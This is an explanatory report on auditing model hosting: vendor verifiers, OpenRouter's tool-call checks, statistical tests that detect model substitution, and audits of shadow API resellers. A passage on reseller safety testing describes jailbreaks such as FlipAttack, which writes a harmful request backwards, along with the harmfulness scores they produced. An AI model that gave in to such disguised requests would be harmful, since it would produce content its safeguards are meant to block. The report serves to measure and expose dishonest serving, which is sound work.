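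### Kimi Vendor Verifier

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader test, Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces the test to complaints about odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, many of which involved wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 in its own API's thinking mode, and checked that customers' software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Wrong settings didn't explain everything, because third-party APIs still did far worse than the official one on LiveBenchmark, a public benchmark, and Moonshot found similar differences across many infrastructure providers.

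The new verifier has six parts:

| Check | What the tester does | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Tests whether the host enforces limits on temperature, top-p and other settings | Wrong sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Has the model read text in images, for about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Asks questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
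| AIME 2025 | Sets mathematics problems with very long answers | Cache bugs and losses from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | Replays the tool-call requests | Wrong decisions to call tools, invalid arguments |
| SWE-Bench | Sets full programming tasks for an agent | Faults that appear only over many steps |

A host must pass the first check before the tester runs the benchmarks, because a wrong temperature setting could distort every score.

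The mathematics test allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens. As a model writes, the server caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A fault in that cache, or a small numerical error from quantization, may not visibly affect a one-line answer but may still spoil a solution that runs for tens of thousands of tokens. Moonshot's own API averaged 98.4% on this test over 32 attempts, so a host serving the model correctly can score only slightly higher, while a fault could lower the score much further.

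The whole sequence took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. A host could manage that when checking a new deployment, but few customers would do it before choosing a supplier. Outsiders also can't run all six parts, because Moonshot did not release the SWE-Bench test, which depends on a sandbox for running code.

Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts but does not appear to have published one by November 2026. The launch announcement contains benchmark scores only for Moonshot's own API. The verifier has had some use outside the company, as NVIDIA names it in its Kimi K2.5 model card as the tool used for the listed evaluation.

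Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, class Moonshot's verifiers as functional tests, which measure whether a service works but not which model it runs. They point out that the two questions can have different answers, since a host's ordinary text may match the reference closely while its tool calls or image handling fail. They count 4,000 calls for the verifiers, against 200 to 250 for one run of a statistical test that compares two services' text, and note that a host could recognise a fixed set of requests.

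### Tests for gpt-oss and MiniMax models

OpenAI published a compatibility test for its gpt-oss models, and its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* gives three reasons hosts might struggle with them. The models use a new conversation format called harmony. They can also call tools while reasoning, so the host has to return that reasoning and the customer's software has to send it back with the tool's result. Finally, the 4-bit format of the weights was new enough that hosts had to adapt their existing code.

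The test sends requests that need a tool and checks whether the model picks the right one and whether the response has the right structure. A good host should have no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is conventionally the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that succeed in all k. If every attempt had a 90% chance of success, pass@4 would be 99.99% and pass^4 only 66%. To get pass^4 above 90%, each attempt has to succeed more than 97% of the time, so pass^k exposes occasional faults that pass@k would miss.

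OpenAI calls this a smoke test and says it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Azure's deployment, which ignored the reasoning setting, might well have passed, because a model that reasons for less time can still call a weather tool correctly. OpenAI therefore also recommends longer evaluations, including AIME with 16 attempts per problem and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 8 attempts per question. Anyone can use these programs, and Willison (2025), in *TIL*, set out to run them on his own laptop. OpenAI's guide contains no results for named hosts and refers readers to Artificial Analysis for them.

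Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, offers a verifier for its M2 models. The version in EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* has only 102 prompts, but it checks for a wider range of problems. One check flags replies that contain reasoning but no answer or tool call, and another flags repeated text. A third uses questions such as one in Japanese about when people give children money at New Year, and fails replies that contain Cyrillic letters.

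MiniMax also checks whether the model keeps a tool's properties in the order the customer declared them. A host might sort them alphabetically because order makes no difference to most software that reads such data, but sorting changes the prompt that the model reads. MiniMax expects a correct host to pass this check every time and to reach 98% on tool-call decisions and on schemas. The 98% threshold allows at most two failures, since there are at most 102 prompts. EvalScope's page has no results for named hosts.

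### OpenRouter's checks on live traffic

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, can measure tool calls from its ordinary traffic. Since August 2025 it has checked that every call has valid JSON (the data format such calls use), a tool name that the customer offered, and arguments that match the schema. In October 2025 it introduced "Exacto" endpoints, which send requests only to selected hosts. Clark (2025) explains in *Provider Variance* that a host qualifies if its calls are among the most accurate, it calls tools about as often as other hosts do, and few customers have blocked it. The first five models with Exacto endpoints were Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, GLM 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 Coder.

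Clark reports that hosts differed much more in the accuracy and frequency of their tool calls than ordinary benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter published only samples of the data at first because it wanted to give hosts a chance to improve. Clark writes that OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its hosts ever lowered quality on purpose. OpenRouter knows these companies well, but they are also its business partners, and its data on tool calls can't be used to determine intent.

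Error rates can mislead if they don't account for how often a model calls tools. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* defines the company's current error rate as the share of requests ending in tool calls that contain at least one invalid call. This excludes requests on which the model should have called a tool and didn't. By roughly this measure, the broken vLLM copy of K2 had an error rate of 12% (30 of 248) and the repaired copy had 24% (318 of 1,325), so judging by the error rate alone, the repairs made things worse.

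In March 2026 OpenRouter replaced the hand-picked lists with automatic ranking, which it applies by default to requests with tools. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that OpenRouter re-evaluates hosts about every five minutes on speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores, and moves outliers to the back of the queue. The listed signals no longer include how often a host calls tools, so the benchmarks, one of which simulates airline customer service, would have to catch a host that fails to call tools when it should.

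Over roughly the first two days, the tool-call error rate fell by 88% for GLM-5 and by 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% to about 1%. It fell from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and by 16% for DeepSeek V3.2. Customers saw fewer errors because their requests went to better hosts. The worse hosts may not have changed.

The ranking also depends on what is normal for each model. OpenRouter sets its benchmark threshold two standard deviations below the median score from roughly the first 21 days of testing. Oliva writes that hosts vary most just after a model's launch, while they are still fixing their software. If testing starts at launch, the threshold could therefore be permanently too lenient. A fault that most hosts share, such as an error in vLLM, would lower the median, so none of them would be an outlier.

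In Oliva's experience, customers tend to blame quantization when the cause is more often the parser that reads tool calls. OpenRouter had seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls. Artificial Analysis' latest results are consistent with this. Two of the five endpoints for Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, returned booking IDs and similar text as numbers. They scored 49.9% and 50.7% on tool calling, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but were within two points of it on the other tests. The other three endpoints matched the reference, including one with 4-bit weights. For GLM-5.3, one endpoint corrupted parameter names and another dropped some arguments and rearranged the rest. These errors are visible in the returned call, so metadata access was enough to describe them, but not to find the faulty code.

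### Did hosts improve after publication?

Many hosts of gpt-oss-120b improved quickly. Clark compares Artificial Analysis' scores from August 11, 2025, six days after the model's release, with those from September, when most hosts had similar results. He had expected this because hosts usually need some weeks to get a new model running well. The publicity coincided with routine repairs, so the scores can't show how much it contributed to the improvement. One host, Fireworks AI, says it found a critical bug in the model's tokenizer code, which turns text into tokens, and shared its fix with everyone. It also claims that OpenAI had under-reported some of the model's benchmark scores.

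Despite the improvement, 5 of 16 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b were still statistically below Artificial Analysis' reference in tests from October and November 2026, well over a year after the release. The same was true of 24 of 103 endpoints across six models. Besides the causes it had reported in August, the firm found that some requests timed out before the model finished.

There is less evidence for Kimi K2. The vLLM engineer's copy improved greatly, and Oliva writes that K2 needed weeks of work after launch even though Moonshot had prepared code for vLLM and SGLang in advance. But the similarity scores are undated, so they can't show whether Nebius, Chutes or AtlasCloud later improved.

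Moonshot has since tried to find faults before customers do. It promised to give infrastructure providers early access to its models, and vLLM (2026) reported in July that selected partners were testing their deployments of Kimi K3 before the weights were released. In the autumn tests, 10 of 12 endpoints for Kimi K3 matched the reference, and the lowest scored 91%. GLM-5.3 did much worse, with 10 of 26 endpoints below the reference and a lowest score of 67%. Early testing may have helped Kimi K3, but all 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also matched their reference, so some models may be easier to host.

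## Can outsiders detect a changed model from its text output alone?

A benchmark scores each reply only as right or wrong, which is one reason it needs so many answers to detect a small change such as 8-bit quantization. The wording of the replies contains much more information. If a model usually opens an answer with one phrase and a host's copy usually opens with another, a few hundred replies can reveal the difference, even if both answer every question correctly.

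Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. An auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution. The test's false-alarm rate, which the auditor usually sets at 1% or 5%, is the share of services matching the reference that it wrongly flags. Its power is the share of services not matching the reference that it correctly flags.

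The main difficulty is the number of possible replies. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256^50 possible replies of 50 tokens, and two sets of replies from the same model may have none in common. So the auditor has to compare how similar the replies are instead of counting exact matches.

### Similarity within and between samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that researchers now commonly use as a baseline for newer ones. It calls two replies to the same prompt similar if they have the same token in many of the same positions. Two 50-token replies that agree in 10 positions have a similarity of 0.2. The test then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference and the service:

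MMD = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two service replies) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference reply and a service reply)

If both sets come from one distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.12 between two reference replies, 0.20 between two service replies, and 0.11 between a reference reply and a service reply. The MMD is then 0.12 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.10. To check whether chance could explain a value that large, the auditor can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets, recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the test flags the service at the 1% level.

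The researchers tried the test on five Llama and Mistral models that they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power to detect quantized and watermarked copies was 77.4%. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so that it can recognise it later. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but this hardly matters in practice because hosts normally serve 16-bit weights or smaller. When the researchers briefly trained Llama 3 8B on programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with programming.

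### The Llama endpoints of 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both reference versions. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each of Fireworks' and Replicate's. None failed at Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI or Anyscale. Testing an endpoint on one kind of task cost less than a dollar.

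The result depended on the prompts. Amazon's copy of Llama 3 8B passed when tested with Wikipedia snippets and programming problems but failed when tested with general instructions.

Together AI's results should be read with some care because Percy Liang co-founded the company. The paper declares this and states that the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication. Together's endpoints passed every test even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass is weak evidence that a host serves a model at its original precision.

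Perplexity's endpoints differed a lot from the reference. The MMD for its Llama 3 8B was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. In the published samples, all three of Perplexity's replies to a prompt about a book of interviews gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988, while the reference replies varied. Gao and colleagues infer that Perplexity's output was less random than the original's. Running the original weights at a lower temperature than they had requested would have that effect, so the large MMD doesn't show that Perplexity was serving another model.

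The MMD test needs several replies to each prompt, and a provider that notices the repetition could give the auditor better service than it gives its customers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending the service each prompt only once. The prompts can be ordinary questions that don't stand out from customers' traffic. For each prompt, the auditor generates many replies with the genuine weights, then ranks the service's reply among them by how likely its tokens are under the genuine model. A reply from the same model is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the service's replies land near one end on prompt after prompt, they come from a different distribution.

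### Monitoring one service over time

An auditor can't run a closed model's weights, so they have to compare the service's current output with its earlier output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with few tokens, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

B3IT relies on prompts for which the model's top two tokens nearly tie, like "know" and "have" in the earlier example of two honest runs. The odds between two tokens are exp(d / T), where d is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens tie exactly, and a tiny change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At T = 1, the odds move from 1:1 to 1.01:1, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At T = 0.001, the odds move to about 22,000:1. The model now almost always gives the same token instead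 of giving each one half the time, so a few replies are enough to detect the change.

At low temperature, a prompt with one clear favourite for the next token gets the same token before and after the change, so the auditor learns nothing. The method therefore depends on prompts whose top tokens are nearly tied, which are easy to find. The auditor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one first word. Rounding and batching make many near-ties behave like exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen.

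In their main set-up, Chauvin and colleagues collected 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, then three replies per prompt at each later check. They tested the method on nine small open-weight models, which they altered by retraining them slightly, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. They scored each method by how often it ranked an altered copy as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. B3IT scored 90% at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The MMD test scored 61% at the same cost and 88% at $67 a year.

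On live services, Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was at Together AI, which redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one on January 29, 2026, according to its public changelog. Because Together disclosed the change, it does not count as a divergence, but detecting it is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory. Two more changes affected copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The researchers suspect that these hosts had moved to DeepSeek-V3.1, as Together had announced for its own service that week, but they have no confirmation. Checking these inexpensive endpoints every hour would have cost about $0.52 each per year.

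B3IT's sensitivity makes it cheap to run but also makes its alarms hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary changes in batching affect token probabilities most when no token is much more likely than the others, and B3IT looks for prompts that produce this situation. Repeated sampling averages out momentary fluctuations, but a permanent move to new chips or serving software could still look like a new model. B3IT is best suited to deciding when to run a slower, more specific test.

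### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider that wants to save money without attracting attention could send one request in ten to a cheaper model. This is called partial substitution, or dilution. Nine replies in ten still come from the advertised model, so the average reply barely changes.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for detecting a changed model from its text output and calculating in advance how many requests this will take. IRIS prompts the service for random output, such as 16 random bits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on many such strings from the claimed model and from possible substitutes scores how untypical each reply is of the claimed model. The researchers call a sufficiently untypical reply a "tell".

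Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the share of the substitute's replies that are tells. Each request then has a probability of at least εq of producing a tell, and the probability that m requests all fail to produce one is at most

(1 − εq)^m ≤ e^(−εqm)

To keep this below a chosen miss probability δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

In one experiment, the claimed model was a 16-bit copy of the smallest Qwen3 model and the substitute was a 4-bit copy. On the 16-bit strings, q was 0.42. If the provider diverts 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, then

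m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 2.996 / 0.042 ≈ 71.3

which rounds up to 72 requests. About seven of these would go to the 4-bit copy, and about three would produce a tell. Eight requests would be enough if the provider diverted everything, and 714 would be necessary if it diverted 1%.

The formula covers only the risk of missing a substitution. An honest service also produces occasional tells, and the researchers use about 5% of replies as the baseline. At that rate, 72 requests to an honest service would produce at least one tell with probability 1 − 0.95^72, or 97.5%, so an auditor who treated any tell as proof would wrongly accuse almost every honest service. Seventy-two requests are enough only if the threshold for a tell is so strict that fewer than about one honest reply in 1,400 crosses it. Setting a threshold that precisely takes several thousand replies from the trusted reference, and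 the stricter threshold may also lower q. If the auditor instead keeps the 5% rate and counts tells, the test needs roughly 500 requests.

When q is close to the false-tell rate, the test fails. In the same experiment, asking for a random number from a range of 100 gave a q of only 0.06. By the formula, 500 requests would be enough. But an honest service would produce an average of 25 tells in 500 replies, and one that diverted 10% of requests would produce 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 30 = 25.5. Chance moves the count by about five either way, so telling the two services apart reliably would take roughly half a million requests. Even the small excess over the 5% false-tell rate was an artefact of reply length, since it vanished when the researchers removed length and format from the classifier's inputs.

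IRIS did reasonably well on commercial models when the substitute answered a large share of requests. The researchers collected replies from 17 models on OpenRouter and mixed them to imitate a dishonest reseller. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution an average of 85% of the time when the substitute answered 30% of requests, 30% when it answered 10%, and 11% when it answered 5%. These averages exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute because they were too hard to distinguish. Many of the excluded pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3. This is a serious gap because a smaller model from the same family is a natural choice for a provider that wants to cut costs unnoticed.

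Chat services also rarely receive requests for random bits. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple filter that recognised all 13 undisguised requests and three of four disguised ones. A provider with such a filter could send those requests to the genuine model and continue to divert the rest.

### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare several hosts of one open-weight model, and it could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in quantization and in the low-level code that runs on the chips. If nearly every pair of honest hosts differs, an auditor can't treat every difference as evidence of substitution.

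In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that honest hosts choose their own default temperature, rules for discarding unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. The auditor's null hypothesis should therefore be that *some* legitimate combination of settings could have produced the replies, which statisticians call a composite null. Gao and colleagues had used a small composite null when they accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit weights.

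API-TAIL exploits a difference in how settings and substitutes affect the text. A changed setting shifts all the replies a little, while partial substitution adds a few replies that are very strange for the claimed model. The auditor runs the claimed model's weights on each reply and computes the surprisal s of each token, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with 3% has 3.5. The score of the whole reply is

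z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where H is the surprisal the model would expect at that position and σ² is its variance. A typical reply scores near zero. The auditor then looks for the temperature at which the scores of all the replies together balance out at zero, which absorbs most of the shift caused by the host's settings. Finally, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3.

To set the threshold for that count, the auditor generates replies from the genuine weights under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. The auditor chooses the threshold so that an honest service would pass at least 95% of the time under each combination. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an endpoint fails if more than 7 of 200 replies score above 3.

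The researchers tested 26 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B that they considered honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and 23 endpoints stayed below 1%. Keeping the rates this low required a broad family of settings. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. They had classified the endpoints as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked, and could not inspect the weights. If one of the endpoints was diverting some requests, the test's failures to flag it would have been counted as correct results.

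To measure the test's statistical power, the researchers mixed real replies from cheaper models with replies from their own copy of the claimed model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution when a cheaper model answered 10% of them.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
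| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The test detects models from other companies almost every time, but it often misses the previous release of the claimed model. With longer replies, it caught Qwen3.6-27B 69% of the time when one host served the model and never when another did. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The second host's settings may well have happened to make the old model's replies look typical of the new one.

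API-TAIL is a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, and its comparison with rival methods needs independent confirmation. The company reports that the MMD and rank tests detected none of the 10% substitutions on short replies once it had recalibrated them for the same family of settings. It adapted both tests itself and gave the MMD test two replies per prompt instead of the usual ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt also detected nothing, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation. An API-TAIL audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. It requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

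### Forty one-word questions

A customer may care less about small deviations than about whether the endpoint runs the right model at all. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their answers to requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few popular answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. For example, one model might keep answering "petrichor" where most answer "lavender".

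Parikh, a researcher at Cornell Tech, put 96 such questions to 94 models, eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, he adds up a score for each candidate over all the answers received:

score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is roughly the number of different answers that all the models gave. The 0.1 keeps one unfamiliar answer from ruling a candidate out. Suppose V is 20, one candidate said "petrichor" in six of eight tries, and another never did. The fractions are 6.1/10 = 0.61 and 0.1/10 = 0.01, so a single "petrichor" multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by 61. With 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% expected from guessing.

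On October 2, 2026, Parikh used it to audit OpenRouter. He sent all 96 questions four times to each of 104 endpoints for 14 open-weight models, with automatic switching between hosts turned off. The whole audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. He could not score eight endpoints: four returned no data, and four offered a model that was not among his 94. Of the remaining 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. These were the other four:

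| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of claimed model among 94 | Extra input tokens billed | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 3 | Another model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | 19 | Probably reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | 12 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | 79 | Unresolved |

The extra tokens are those billed beyond what other hosts of the same model billed for the same message. The count comes from metadata, not from the replies, and Parikh needed it to explain the mismatches.

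For Llama 4 Maverick, the evidence of a different model is very strong. When asked its name, the endpoint's model answered Gemma 4 in two of three tries, while the models at two other Maverick hosts always named Llama. A model's account of itself is unreliable, but the billed token counts also matched Gemma's. Different models split text into tokens differently. For three test messages, this endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly as hosts of Gemma 4 31B did, while Maverick's other hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. Ordinary customers were affected too. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the host, four of ten Maverick requests came back with Gemma's token counts.

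The Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered without reasoning first, unlike the other hosts' endpoints. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those hosts, the three he could score also looked like Kimi K2, the older model without reasoning. A changed setting is therefore enough to explain the mismatch, though he can't rule out that the host was serving Kimi K2. The endpoint's 19 extra tokens fell to one when he supplied his own system prompt, which suggests the host inserts a default prompt when the customer sends none.

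Mistral itself runs the Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint. The company may have been serving a newer release under the old name, or the old weights with a fixed 12-token addition to every prompt. Both releases split text the same way, so billed token counts could not show which explanation was right. An auditor who had used this API as the trusted reference might have wrongly suspected the three hosts that did match.

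The endpoint advertised as DeepSeek V4 Flash narrowly failed. The claimed model scored only slightly below the best match, which changed to Grok 4.5 in later runs. The endpoint billed 79 extra tokens, as did two other hosts that passed. But its model reasoned at far greater length than a comparison host's, and once listed "trained by Google" among its supposed instructions. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests that the endpoint wasn't serving the claimed weights, but doesn't say which model it was.

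He also checked whether his reference profiles had caused the four mismatches, since he had collected them through OpenRouter without choosing the hosts. He rebuilt each profile from the hosts that had matched and scored the endpoints again. All four mismatches remained, and only one of the 91 other endpoints he could recheck stopped matching, by a very small margin.

The 92 matches in 96 suggest that OpenRouter's listed hosts rarely substitute an entirely different model. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate audit of unofficial resellers that found failures far more often. Parikh's method also can't confirm that a host is serving the exact original weights, because it always picks the nearest of its 94 candidates. A quantized or lightly retrained copy would probably still match the original, and a model outside the candidate list would be identified as the most similar one on it. He didn't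 test whether the method could detect partial substitution.

### From a difference to an explanation

In a second test, Parikh checked whether each endpoint's answers differed statistically from those of the model's other hosts. The test flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, but 18 of these still matched their advertised model. Different reasoning settings explain some of the differences. Of the 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason on nearly every question and three never did.

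Added system prompts can also make these tests flag a model that is the one advertised. In experiments by Wang, Zhao and colleagues that Parikh cites, a hidden system prompt made the MMD test reject the advertised model 67% of the time and the rank test reject it 53% of the time. API-TAIL flagged one Qwen endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. The text had changed, but the host documents that it adds its own system prompt, which explains the difference.

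An auditor who tests many endpoints must also expect false alarms. If 2 of 100 hosts divert requests, and a test catches 90% of such hosts but wrongly flags 6.9% of honest ones, the worst rate Mei and colleagues measured, it would flag about two dishonest hosts and seven honest ones. Repeating the test would clear honest hosts flagged by chance, but not those flagged because of an unusual setting.

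Strong evidence of which model an endpoint serves may not show why it serves that model. Parikh reported the Maverick finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on October 14. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By October 20, the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. The substitution has been measured, but it remains unconfirmed and the provider disputes it. A mistyped entry in a routing table or a decision to save money could have sent Maverick's customers to Gemma. Both would produce the same replies, and only the provider's internal records could show which happened.

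## When has a request been answered by a different model altogether?

OpenRouter discloses which host answers each request, so Parikh could test the hosts one at a time. Many other resellers don't disclose where their answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. A shadow API offers proprietary models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them, sells its own keys or credits, and doesn't document how requests reach the developer. OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure don't count as shadow APIs because their routes are public.

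People use shadow APIs partly because OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and partly because of price. Researchers face both problems, and the audit found that a good deal of published work used these services.

### Shadow APIs in published research

The auditors started with 2,113 papers with released code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model's API, and the code for 21 of those 92 contained the address of a shadow API. The auditors then searched GitHub for those addresses, found repositories that contained other addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers.

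The audit also reports more than 5,900 citations by December 6, 2025, but attributes them in one passage to the most widely used service alone and in another to the papers as a whole. The 21 in 92 is probably more useful, because it comes from a defined sample. But an address in a repository shows only that the authors had set up the service, not that their published results came through it or that those results are wrong. Zhang and colleagues withheld the papers' titles and drew no inference of misconduct.

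Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the auditors wrote up their findings. Eleven services used the open-source gateway OneAPI or similar software. Such a gateway puts accounts at several developers behind one address, issues keys to customers and routes each request. The operator can send a request for GPT-5 to OpenAI or, just as easily, somewhere else.

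### Three resellers against the official APIs

The auditors tested three of the 17 services, which they labelled A, E and H because they ranked first, fifth and eighth by GitHub stars. They chose these services because all three were popular, open to the public, and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent the same prompts to the developers' own APIs as a trusted reference and ran each test three times.

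On AIME 2025 and GPQA, average accuracy at service A was 9.8 percentage points lower than through the official APIs, compared with 6.5 points lower at service H and 2.6 at service E. The largest gaps were for reasoning models. At A, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower on AIME, equivalent to 12 of the 30 problems, and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.9 points lower. On medical and legal questions, average accuracy was about 15 to 17 points lower at all three services.

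To test safety, the auditors sent harmful requests from two standard collections, disguised with four known jailbreaks, and had GPT-4o-mini score how harmful each reply was. The biggest differences came from FlipAttack, which writes the request backwards. On one collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API and 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. A researcher who tested Gemini only through these services would have concluded that it was safer than it is. The auditors also report that A doubled GPT-5-mini's harmfulness score under another attack, but the rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is too small to deserve much weight.

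These gaps don't identify the model that answered. To identify it, the auditors used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap. The program sends a model a set of chosen questions, converts the replies into a list of numbers, and measures the distance between that list and the lists for known models. The table shows the nearest known model for each endpoint. "Distant" means the program picked the right model, but the distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

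| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct, distant | Gemma 2 9B |
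| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more were distant. When the auditors tried LLMmap on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance can't explain eleven. But the trial didn't measure how often a reseller's own system prompt would cause a false match. Separately, the MMD test described earlier rejected 40 of 66 combinations of endpoint and question set.

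### How strong is each mismatch?

H's GPT-4o-mini endpoint is among the best-supported cases. Its fingerprint matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, its AIME score fell sharply, and its answers failed the statistical test on both exams. When the auditors ran Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 3.3% on AIME, far below the official GPT-4o-mini's 14.4%. On GPQA the two models scored 42.9% and 44.6%, so a customer who checked the endpoint only with GPQA would hardly have noticed the difference. H charged 1.09 times OpenAI's price.

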